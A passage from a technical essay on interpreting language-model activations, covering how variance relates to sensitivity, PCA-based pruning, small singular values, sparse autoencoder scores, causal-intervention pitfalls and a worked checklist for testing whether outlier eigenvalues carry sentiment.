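The weighted method had lower perplexity than SliceGPT in every model at every level of compression. One of the largest reported gains was on Llama-3.2-3B with 30% deleted, where perplexity was 30.14 instead of 57.17. SliceGPT raised the loss by 1.58 nats and the weighted method by 0.94, so choosing different directions avoided about 40% of the increase. Estimating H for Llama-3.1-8B took nine minutes, on top of about an hour for the rest of the procedure.

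Even with the weighting, perplexity rises from 11.76 to 30.14, more than two and a half times the original. Part of this increase may come from the method's approximations. The method uses a single average H for all tokens, even though a shift of a given size probably matters much less to a token with massive activations, because each layer rescales its input. It also treats the deletions at different layers as independent. But the simplest explanation is that a model of this size can lose few directions without getting much worse.

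### Does sensitivity rise with variance?

If the output were more sensitive to high-variance directions, the top of the spectrum would matter even more than we would expect from its variance. If the output were more sensitive to low-variance directions, as in the parity network, that sensitivity would partly offset their low variance.

The mathematics doesn't require either pattern. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives an example in which a model responds consistently to one direction across contexts. Its response to a second direction has the same size but changes sign between contexts, so it averages to zero. The activations have variance β along the first direction and 1 along the second, so the first direction holds β/(1 + β) of the variance, which approaches zero as β shrinks. When β is small, swapping the two variances raises that share to nearly 100% without changing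 how the model responds. Any link between variance and sensitivity in a real model must therefore come from training.

Salfati measured sensitivity in GPT-2 by adding noise along each principal component, with a size equal to 1% of the activation's length, and recording how much the predicted probabilities changed. Averaged over tokens, the effect was about the same for all 768 directions. Like Thrash and colleagues, Salfati defines importance as variance times sensitivity and concludes that importance must be spread broadly across the directions.

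If sensitivity were uniform, importance would be proportional to variance and just as concentrated. The 8 directions with 95% of the variance would then have 95% of the importance, but keeping only those 8 ruined the model's performance. Either sensitivity is less uniform than the measurement suggests, or the formula is inaccurate for edits this large. The enormous variance of massive activations could also explain part of the mismatch.

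A second measurement in the same paper has a similar problem. In the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral, Salfati looked for the 128 directions in a middle block that best predicted the activations in the last block. These overlapped by only 4% with the top 128 principal components. That is close to chance, since two random sets of 128 directions among Mistral's 4,096 would overlap by about 3%, if overlap means the average share of one set's directions that lies within the other. But Salfati used canonical correlation analysis, which rescales the activations to remove differences in variance before it looks for predictive directions, so there is no particular reason to expect it to find the high-variance ones.

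Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found that sensitivity differs greatly between directions. They turned activations in an early layer towards various directions and measured how the rest of the model responded. Turning towards the most sensitive directions changed the predicted probabilities up to about 70 times as much as turning towards the least sensitive ones. They also confirmed that small changes have almost no effect, and that the effect grows quickly only once the activation has moved far enough. Salfati's 1% noise may have been too small to reach that point, which would make every direction look equally unimportant.

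High variance may also make a direction more likely to be used later, even when that variance didn't originally reflect importance. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of their small networks. When the easy and the hard feature both predicted the new label very well, the classifiers relied more on the easy one.

In language models, the pruning results suggest that variance and sensitivity are at most loosely linked. If the principal components were also the eigenvectors of H, and sensitivity always rose with variance, then the directions with the least variance would also have the smallest product of variance and sensitivity. Weighting by H would therefore select the same directions as SliceGPT, but the weighted method selected different ones and did better.

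Even where the top components matter as a group, they may not be the units in which the model computes. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by comparing pairs of directions with mixtures of the two. If two directions are separate features, activations should have to move further along an equal mixture than along either direction alone to produce the same response. They summarise the comparison with an exponent p, which is 2 when the mixture has no disadvantage after allowing for each direction's sensitivity, and above 2 when it has one, as expected if the directions are separate features.

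They built one set of directions from matched sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". These gave an average p of 2.42, which means that an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be pushed about 6% further than either one alone to have the same effect. This difference is modest, but it appeared in all six models they tested. Top principal components gave an average of 2.03, the same as random directions, so in this early layer the model is no more sensitive to a principal component than to a mixture of two. The test doesn't show whether the model is more sensitive to high-variance directions than to low-variance ones, because it only compares directions with their mixtures.

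*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) finds that the direction associated with a model's prediction is almost at right angles to the principal axes, at 83.8 degrees for one set of prompts and 85.8 for another. The squared cosines are only 1.2% and 0.5%. It also warns that measures based on outputs can miss directions that matter to the model's internal computation but have little effect on its final scores. A sensitivity estimate like H could therefore be too low for some directions.

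### Small singular values in the weights

One can also look in the weight matrices for information outside the outliers. A weight matrix W stretches its inputs by different factors along different directions, and these factors are its singular values. Their squares are the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which Martin and Mahoney studied. A small singular value means the layer responds weakly to one direction of its input.

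In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the singular values of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with the Marchenko–Pastur law. As expected, many matrices had outliers above the noise band. Some, including the feed-forward matrices of Pythia, also had singular values below it. The input directions for these small values often lined up with eigenvectors of the activation covariance. In BERT, the cosine between them exceeded 0.5, whereas the best match among 768 random directions would be about 0.12.

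Staats and colleagues tested whether the small singular values matter in Pythia. They sorted the singular values of each matrix into ten equal groups by size, then set one group to zero in every matrix of a given type. Deleting the largest tenth always caused a large rise in perplexity. In the feed-forward matrices, deleting the smallest tenth raised perplexity more than deleting groups from the middle. The stock market data similarly had information both above and below the noise band.

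This doesn't show that low-variance activations matter. A direction's contribution to a layer's output depends on the square of its singular value multiplied by the variance of the input along it. A singular value of 0.1 with an input variance of 1,000 gives a product of 10, compared with 1 for a singular value of 1 and an input variance of 1. Staats and colleagues looked for the best match among the eigenvectors of the covariance, whatever their eigenvalues. Some small singular values may therefore matter because they limit the effect of a high-variance input.

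Staats and colleagues also argue that small singular values become important mainly through fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and deleted the smallest tenth of the singular values either before or after fine-tuning. Deleting them beforehand hardly changed the final accuracy, but deleting them afterwards reduced it sharply. They use this result to reconcile two earlier findings. Hsu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned their models first and found small singular values essential, while Sharma and colleagues (2023) did no further fine-tuning and found that removing them could help. Staats and colleagues warn that compressing a model after safety training could erase some of that training, though they didn't test this.

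The BoolQ experiment is ambiguous for the same reason as RMT-KD: fine-tuning after a deletion can repair the damage. The small values may have mattered until the model learned to do without them. The Pythia results support this explanation, since deleting the smallest values from the feed-forward matrices did harm when there was no fine-tuning.

A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that even weights that are actually random can be indispensable. Staats and colleagues trained one network fully on CIFAR-10 and another with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. The fully trained network reached 53.5% accuracy, and the one with frozen layers reached 46%. They then deleted singular values from the first two layers of each network until 80% of the total was gone. The fully trained network still reached 50%, but the one with frozen layers fell to chance accuracy.

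The frozen layers had untrained, random weights, which follow the Marchenko–Pastur law. But these layers still passed on information about the images, and the later layers had learned to use it in the form those weights produced. Removing part of a spectrum can therefore harm a network even when the spectrum fits the Marchenko–Pastur law perfectly.

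## How can one tell whether high variance means anything?

An analyst can tell only by checking the high-variance directions against something other than variance, such as labels, the network's output or a second training run. Skipping that check causes errors even in careful work, because many standard tools give more weight to directions with higher variance.

### A good score that hides a large error

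Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for interpreting a language model's activations. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Researchers often grade it by the share of the activations' variance it explains.

Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders that explained 99.96% of the variance in the middle layer of Qwen-2.5-7B. But the first principal component alone holds about 99.9% of that variance, and the autoencoders missed 33% of the rest.

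The size of this distortion depends on PC1's share of the variance, w. Let F₁ be the fraction of variance that the autoencoder misses along PC1, and F₂ the fraction it misses everywhere else. The total fraction missed is the weighted average

F = wF₁ + (1 − w)F₂.

The autoencoder rebuilds PC1 almost perfectly, so its error there, F₁, is close to zero and the reported error is F ≈ (1 − w)F₂, where w is PC1's share of the variance. The error outside PC1, F₂, is therefore about 1/(1 − w) times the reported error. That factor is 2 if PC1 holds half the variance, and about 890 in Qwen. Delisle and Tan found that the formula matched the measured ratio to within 0.2% in every model they checked.

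Autoencoders with equal scores can therefore miss very different fractions of the variance outside PC1. If an autoencoder misses 0.5% of the total variance, all of it outside PC1, it misses about 1.7% of the non-PC1 variance in Gemma-2-9B, where PC1 accounts for 70% of the total, and about 17% in GPT-2, where PC1 accounts for 97%.

The median ratio also varies among publicly released dictionaries. It was 98.8 for the Qwen Scope set but at most 1.05 for several others, including OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-2, which rescales each activation before encoding it. Qwen Scope's developers had left extreme activations out of training. When Delisle and Tan left out roughly the same ones, about 0.8% of the total, the ratio fell to about 1.03 in the layers they tested.

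Massive activations also distort the ranking of features by importance, which is commonly measured by how much the language model's loss rises when a feature is set to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features ranked highest by this measure had no close match in a second autoencoder trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random.

This happens because many different sets of features can rebuild PC1. Suppose two features lie at 60 degrees to PC1, on opposite sides of it. In equal amounts, they add up to a vector exactly along PC1 because their sideways parts cancel. A pair tilted in another direction would work equally well, so different training runs can learn different pairs. Removing one feature leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, so the rebuilt activation points 60 degrees away from PC1. The loss then rises sharply, even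 if neither feature means anything alone. In GPT-2, removing only the sideways part of each top feature, which left PC1 intact, caused 97.5% of the increase in loss.

To fix this, Delisle and Tan subtract PC1, train the autoencoder on what remains, and add PC1 back afterwards. In the models with this problem, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. PC1 is only part of the cause, since penalising large feature values without subtracting PC1 also raised recurrence in GPT-2, from 6.4% to 94.9%.

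A feature that recurs is not necessarily more meaningful. Delisle and Tan used the 20 most informative features of each autoencoder to classify texts by sentiment, news topic and emotion. In every model, removing PC1 from the training data changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point.

### Distorted comparisons

Cosine similarity, a standard measure of how alike two activations are, has a similar weakness. Suppose two activations both have the value 100 in one coordinate and unrelated values with variance 1 in the other 767. Their cosine similarity is about 10,000/10,767, or 0.93. Without the large coordinate, it would be close to zero. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate cosine similarity between a language model's representations of words, and Delisle and Tan compare their own result with this finding.

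A few inputs can have the same effect as a few coordinates. Comparisons between a network's layers can show blocks of neighbouring layers that look alike. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced these blocks to a small number of datapoints.

Comparisons between networks can also mislead. Representational similarity analysis tests whether pairs of inputs that have similar activations in one network also have similar activations in another. Lampinen and colleagues applied it to networks that computed easy features, hard features or both. A network that computed both looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy feature, and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on the same set of hard features appeared less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy features of the same inputs.

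Some of that difference is real, since networks can compute a hard feature in several ways. But someone who took similar activations as evidence of similar computation would pair up the wrong networks. Lampinen and colleagues warn that comparisons between brains and AI models could have the same bias.

### Simplified models that fail on new data

Researchers often project a network's vectors onto a few top components and study the simpler version. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the simpler version behaves like the original on unfamiliar data.

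Friedman and colleagues trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. An attention head computes a query and a key for each token, and each token attends most to the tokens whose keys best match its query. They projected the queries and keys of the second layer onto their top few directions and ran the rest of the network unchanged.

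With four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original stayed almost perfect, but the simplified version often made different predictions. The top directions seemed to capture coarse properties, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but miss finer distinctions that the network needed for harder sequences. With eight directions, the simplified version still failed on some sequences 11 or 12 deep that the original predicted correctly.

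The gap also appeared in larger transformers trained to complete Java code. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head that seemed to copy earlier words. On repeated words, the simplified version agreed with the original 75% of the time for Java and as little as 61% for languages the network had not seen. They found no clear gap for Java code nested more deeply than in training.

A simplification can also make a network look better than it is. In the bracket task, when each token was forced to put all its attention on its best match, the simplified network behaved much like the original on most new data but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. The networks were small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified one part at a time, so the size of the effect in current language models is unknown.

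One possible cause is that the top directions came from familiar data, in which case fitting them on more varied data would help. The other is that some features matter mainly for hard inputs and have little variance in any dataset, so refitting would not necessarily help.

### Tests with labels and controls

To find out which directions predict a label, an analyst can sort the principal components by eigenvalue, divide them into bands of equal size, and train a classifier on each band. Rescaling every component to unit variance first keeps the low-variance ones from being at a disadvantage because of their scale. This tests the claim that the outliers hold the label information and the bulk holds none. The test cannot show that the network uses that information, since directions that predict a property equally well can have very different effects on the output, as Marks and Tegmark found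 for truth.

Accurate prediction doesn't show that training created the information either. In the experiment on easy and hard features, Lampinen and colleagues could read the easy feature from the second-to-last layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, because the random layers had passed it on. Repeating the test on an untrained copy can therefore help show what the network learned, but not what it uses. The trained network used the easy feature even though an untrained one already contained it.

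Training the classifier on shuffled labels checks whether it is too flexible. A linear classifier with 768 inputs can usually fit any labelling of 500 texts perfectly, so high accuracy on those same texts isn't evidence that the activations carry information about the labels. On new texts, accuracy with shuffled labels should fall to chance. Shuffling the labels before training the network itself instead tests whether outliers require a real task. Neural collapse also occurs with random labels, which suggests that they don't.

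Another control replaces the outliers with the same number of other directions. Random directions are a weak comparison because they keep so little of the difference between classes. Suppose a layer has 4,096 coordinates with equal noise in each, and two classes lie four standard deviations apart, so a classifier is right 98% of the time. Twelve random directions keep on average 12/4,096 of the squared distance between the classes, which leaves the classes 0.22 standard deviations apart and would lower accuracy to about 54%. Components 13 to 24 are a harder comparison, and the bottom 12 test whether the low end of the spectrum carries any task information.

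Repeating the analysis on a different part of the data shows whether the directions are stable. Eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues can mix from one sample to the next, so the analyst should compare whole subspaces. Even subspaces may not match across separately trained networks, because each network can arrange its coordinates differently. In that case, the analyst can compare the results of each test instead. Stable directions are not necessarily relevant to the task, since a constant that attention uses will also reappear in every sample.

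Testing a finding on data from another source shows whether it holds beyond the texts that produced it. It helps to run this test twice, once with the original components and once with components refitted to the new data. If only the refitted components work, the model still represents the property, but the original directions were specific to the first dataset.

### Tests that edit the activation

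To find out whether a network uses a subspace, the analyst has to change the activation and measure the effect on the output. Removing the subspace tests whether it is necessary, and keeping only the subspace tests whether it is sufficient. A subspace can be sufficient but not necessary if the network stores the same information elsewhere. The analyst has to run both tests without retraining the network, because retraining would repair the damage.

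A third option is to look for influence outside the top components. Liu and Chen (2026) did this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* for three tasks, including choosing "he" or "she" and making a verb agree with its subject. They searched for a single direction along which copying one prompt's value into another prompt would switch the model's answer. They excluded the top components and the direction that an unrestricted search had found. The table shows how often the best remaining direction switched the answer in Pythia-6.9B.

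| Components excluded | Pronoun gender | Verb agreement | Choosing between two names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 23.8% |
| Top 4 | 27.2% | 18.7% | 8.8% |
| Top 32 | 1.1% | 8.5% | 2.4% |

Much of the influence therefore lay outside PC1 but within the top 32 components. This somewhat supports the popular reading, but the prompts came from fixed templates, such as "The king from Paris said that". As with other matched texts, little else varied that could have accounted for the top components.

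The damage an edit does depends on the size of the change as well as its direction. Removing a random direction barely moves the activation, whereas removing PC1 can move it a long way. A fairer control moves each activation along a random direction by the same distance that removing PC1 would.

The replacement value matters too. Using the average for each position separates a needed constant from varying information, as the substitution experiment on PC1 showed, but it can fail when massive tokens occur at different positions in different texts. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's sparse autoencoder features by the damage from several kinds of replacement. Only 5.5% of the top 50 recurred in a second run when they set features to zero, compared with 83% when they replaced only non-zero values with other non-zero values of the same feature. A feature's rank can therefore depend on whether the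 test removes its normal contribution or only changes its size.

### When an edit works for the wrong reason

Editing an activation can also produce one that the network never has on real inputs. Suppose normal activations fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Replacing the second coordinate of (1, 0) with that of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found shifts away from normal activations with three common kinds of edit, including replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction.

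They argue that a shift is harmless to many claims if it doesn't affect later layers. It is harmful if it activates a pathway that real inputs leave inactive, because the network may then produce the expected answer through a computation it never normally uses. That is a problem for anyone explaining the network's normal computation, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to control the output.

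Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a small network that shows how this can happen. It copies a number x through three hidden units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃.

The output does not depend on h₁, although h₁ varies exactly as much as h₃. The unit h₂ never varies, but the output would change a lot if it did. Only h₃ carries the number from input to output.

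If we run the network on x = 1 but replace the activation's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) with the one from a run on x = 5, the hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output changes from 1 to 5. The difference in h₁ between the two runs determines the size of the edit, and the edit changes the output by turning on h₂. The unit that really carries x, h₃, stays at 1, so the direction only appears to carry x.

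Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2. They gave it sentences to complete in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands some milk to someone. The right answer is Mary, and they searched the activations of one feed-forward block for a direction that would switch the answer to John. The best direction reduced the log-odds of Mary over John by 47%. Yet replacing the block's entire activation increased them by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero, the reduction shrank to 13.5%.

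The same check confirmed a direction found in the residual stream. This direction reduced GPT-2's preference for the correct name by 141%, so on average the model favoured the wrong one. With its ignored part removed, the direction still reduced the preference by 127.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They see these effects as facts about how networks represent information, and argue that the check can reject a sound direction. When they removed the ignored part of h₃, the unit that does carry x in the small network, the edit raised the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5.

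That result depends on scale, because Wu and colleagues used the shortened vector left after the removal. Makelov and colleagues define the edit as replacing the whole component along the same line. That edit changes the hidden units to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output to 5, so h₃ passes. But the misleading direction also passes, because this network has a single output and the removal leaves every direction that affects the output on the same line. The small network is therefore too simple to show whether the check works.

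Wu and colleagues' criticism of the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. The direction in the feed-forward block switched the answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the one in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues conclude that the search found nothing relevant in the feed-forward block. They point out that a fall in a model's confidence from 50.5% to 50.25% would also count as a reduction of about 50% in log-odds. Makelov and colleagues argue that several parts of the model share this task, so one part that shifts half the log-odds still matters. Wu and colleagues also object to a second experiment, on recalled facts, because Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

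To address the dispute, Liu and Chen planted pathways in four language models, so they knew which edits relied on them. None of the pathways responded to any of the unedited test prompts. On the pronoun task, searches for the most effective direction usually found the planted pathway. For the three kinds of pathway that made individual neurons behave unusually, the planted pathway accounted for 81–100% of the successful edits.

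Checking whether an edited activation looked normal did not expose these cases. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures ranked edits that worked through a planted pathway as closer to normal than genuine edits, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46. Liu and Chen's check on later layers did better. They kept the neurons there within their range in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared.

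In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits failed this check. That supports the view that the problem is rare in practice, but the check doesn't detect every form of it. It caught 80–94% of the planted cases in which single neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% of those in which only the combination of neurons was abnormal. One exception to the low failure rate was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successful edits on verb agreement failed the check when Liu and Chen excluded the top one or four components from the search.

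PCA chooses its directions without using the network's output, so it isn't biased toward finding inactive pathways. This is fairly reassuring for the popular view that the largest eigenvalues carry task information. The bigger risk is that removing a top component pushes the activation far outside its usual range.

### Do these 12 outliers hold sentiment?

Suppose an analyst records a language model's activations on film reviews, finds 12 eigenvalues above the bulk, and claims that these outliers carry the information about sentiment. The layer has 4,096 coordinates, half the reviews are positive, and a classifier using the whole activation is right 92% of the time. The table gives invented results that would support the claim or count against it.

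| Test | Supports the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the sentiment of new reviews from the 12 | 90% correct | 50% correct |
| Predict it from the other 4,084 components | 50% correct | 90% correct |
| Predict it from components 13 to 24 | 50% correct | 90% correct |
| Predict it from the 12 top components of an untrained copy | 50% correct | 90% correct |
| Remove the 12 and ask the model for the sentiment | Answers fall to chance, other abilities survive | Answers stay the same, or every ability fails |
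| Replace the 12 with their averages for each position | Answers fall to chance | Answers return to normal |
| Swap the 12 between a positive and a negative review | The answers swap | The answers stay the same |
| Repeat with product reviews | Similar results | Prediction and edits both fail |
| Repeat with new film reviews and a retrained model | Similar results | Results change each time |

If the 12 outliers predict sentiment no better than chance on new reviews, the claim has little support left. If the other 4,084 components also reach 90%, the claim only needs narrowing, since the outliers do predict sentiment but the bulk is not noise. If the untrained copy scores high, the information may come from the words of the review without any learning, though the trained model could still use it.

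The removal test needs the most care. If removing the 12 outlier directions ruins the model's grammar as well as its answers about sentiment, they may include a constant that attention depends on. Replacing their values with averages would help reveal this. If removal changes nothing, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere. Keeping only the 12 wouldn't show whether they carry the information, because a language model could hardly run on so few directions.

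Swapping is more specific, especially between reviews that differ in a single word, such as "wonderful" and "terrible". The analyst should also check that the model's other answers, such as the name of the film's director, stay the same. A successful swap would be good evidence that the model uses something in the subspace to judge sentiment, provided activations in later layers stay within their normal range.

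Even then, "these 12 outliers" would probably be too broad a description of what carries sentiment. A linear classifier for two classes scores each review by a single weighted sum, so it uses one direction inside the 12-dimensional subspace to classify sentiment. That direction may combine several eigenvectors. The analyst can swap values along that direction alone, then along only the other 11 dimensions. If only the first swap changes the answers, sentiment lies along that one direction, and the variance in the other 11 dimensions comes from something else, such as genre or review length.
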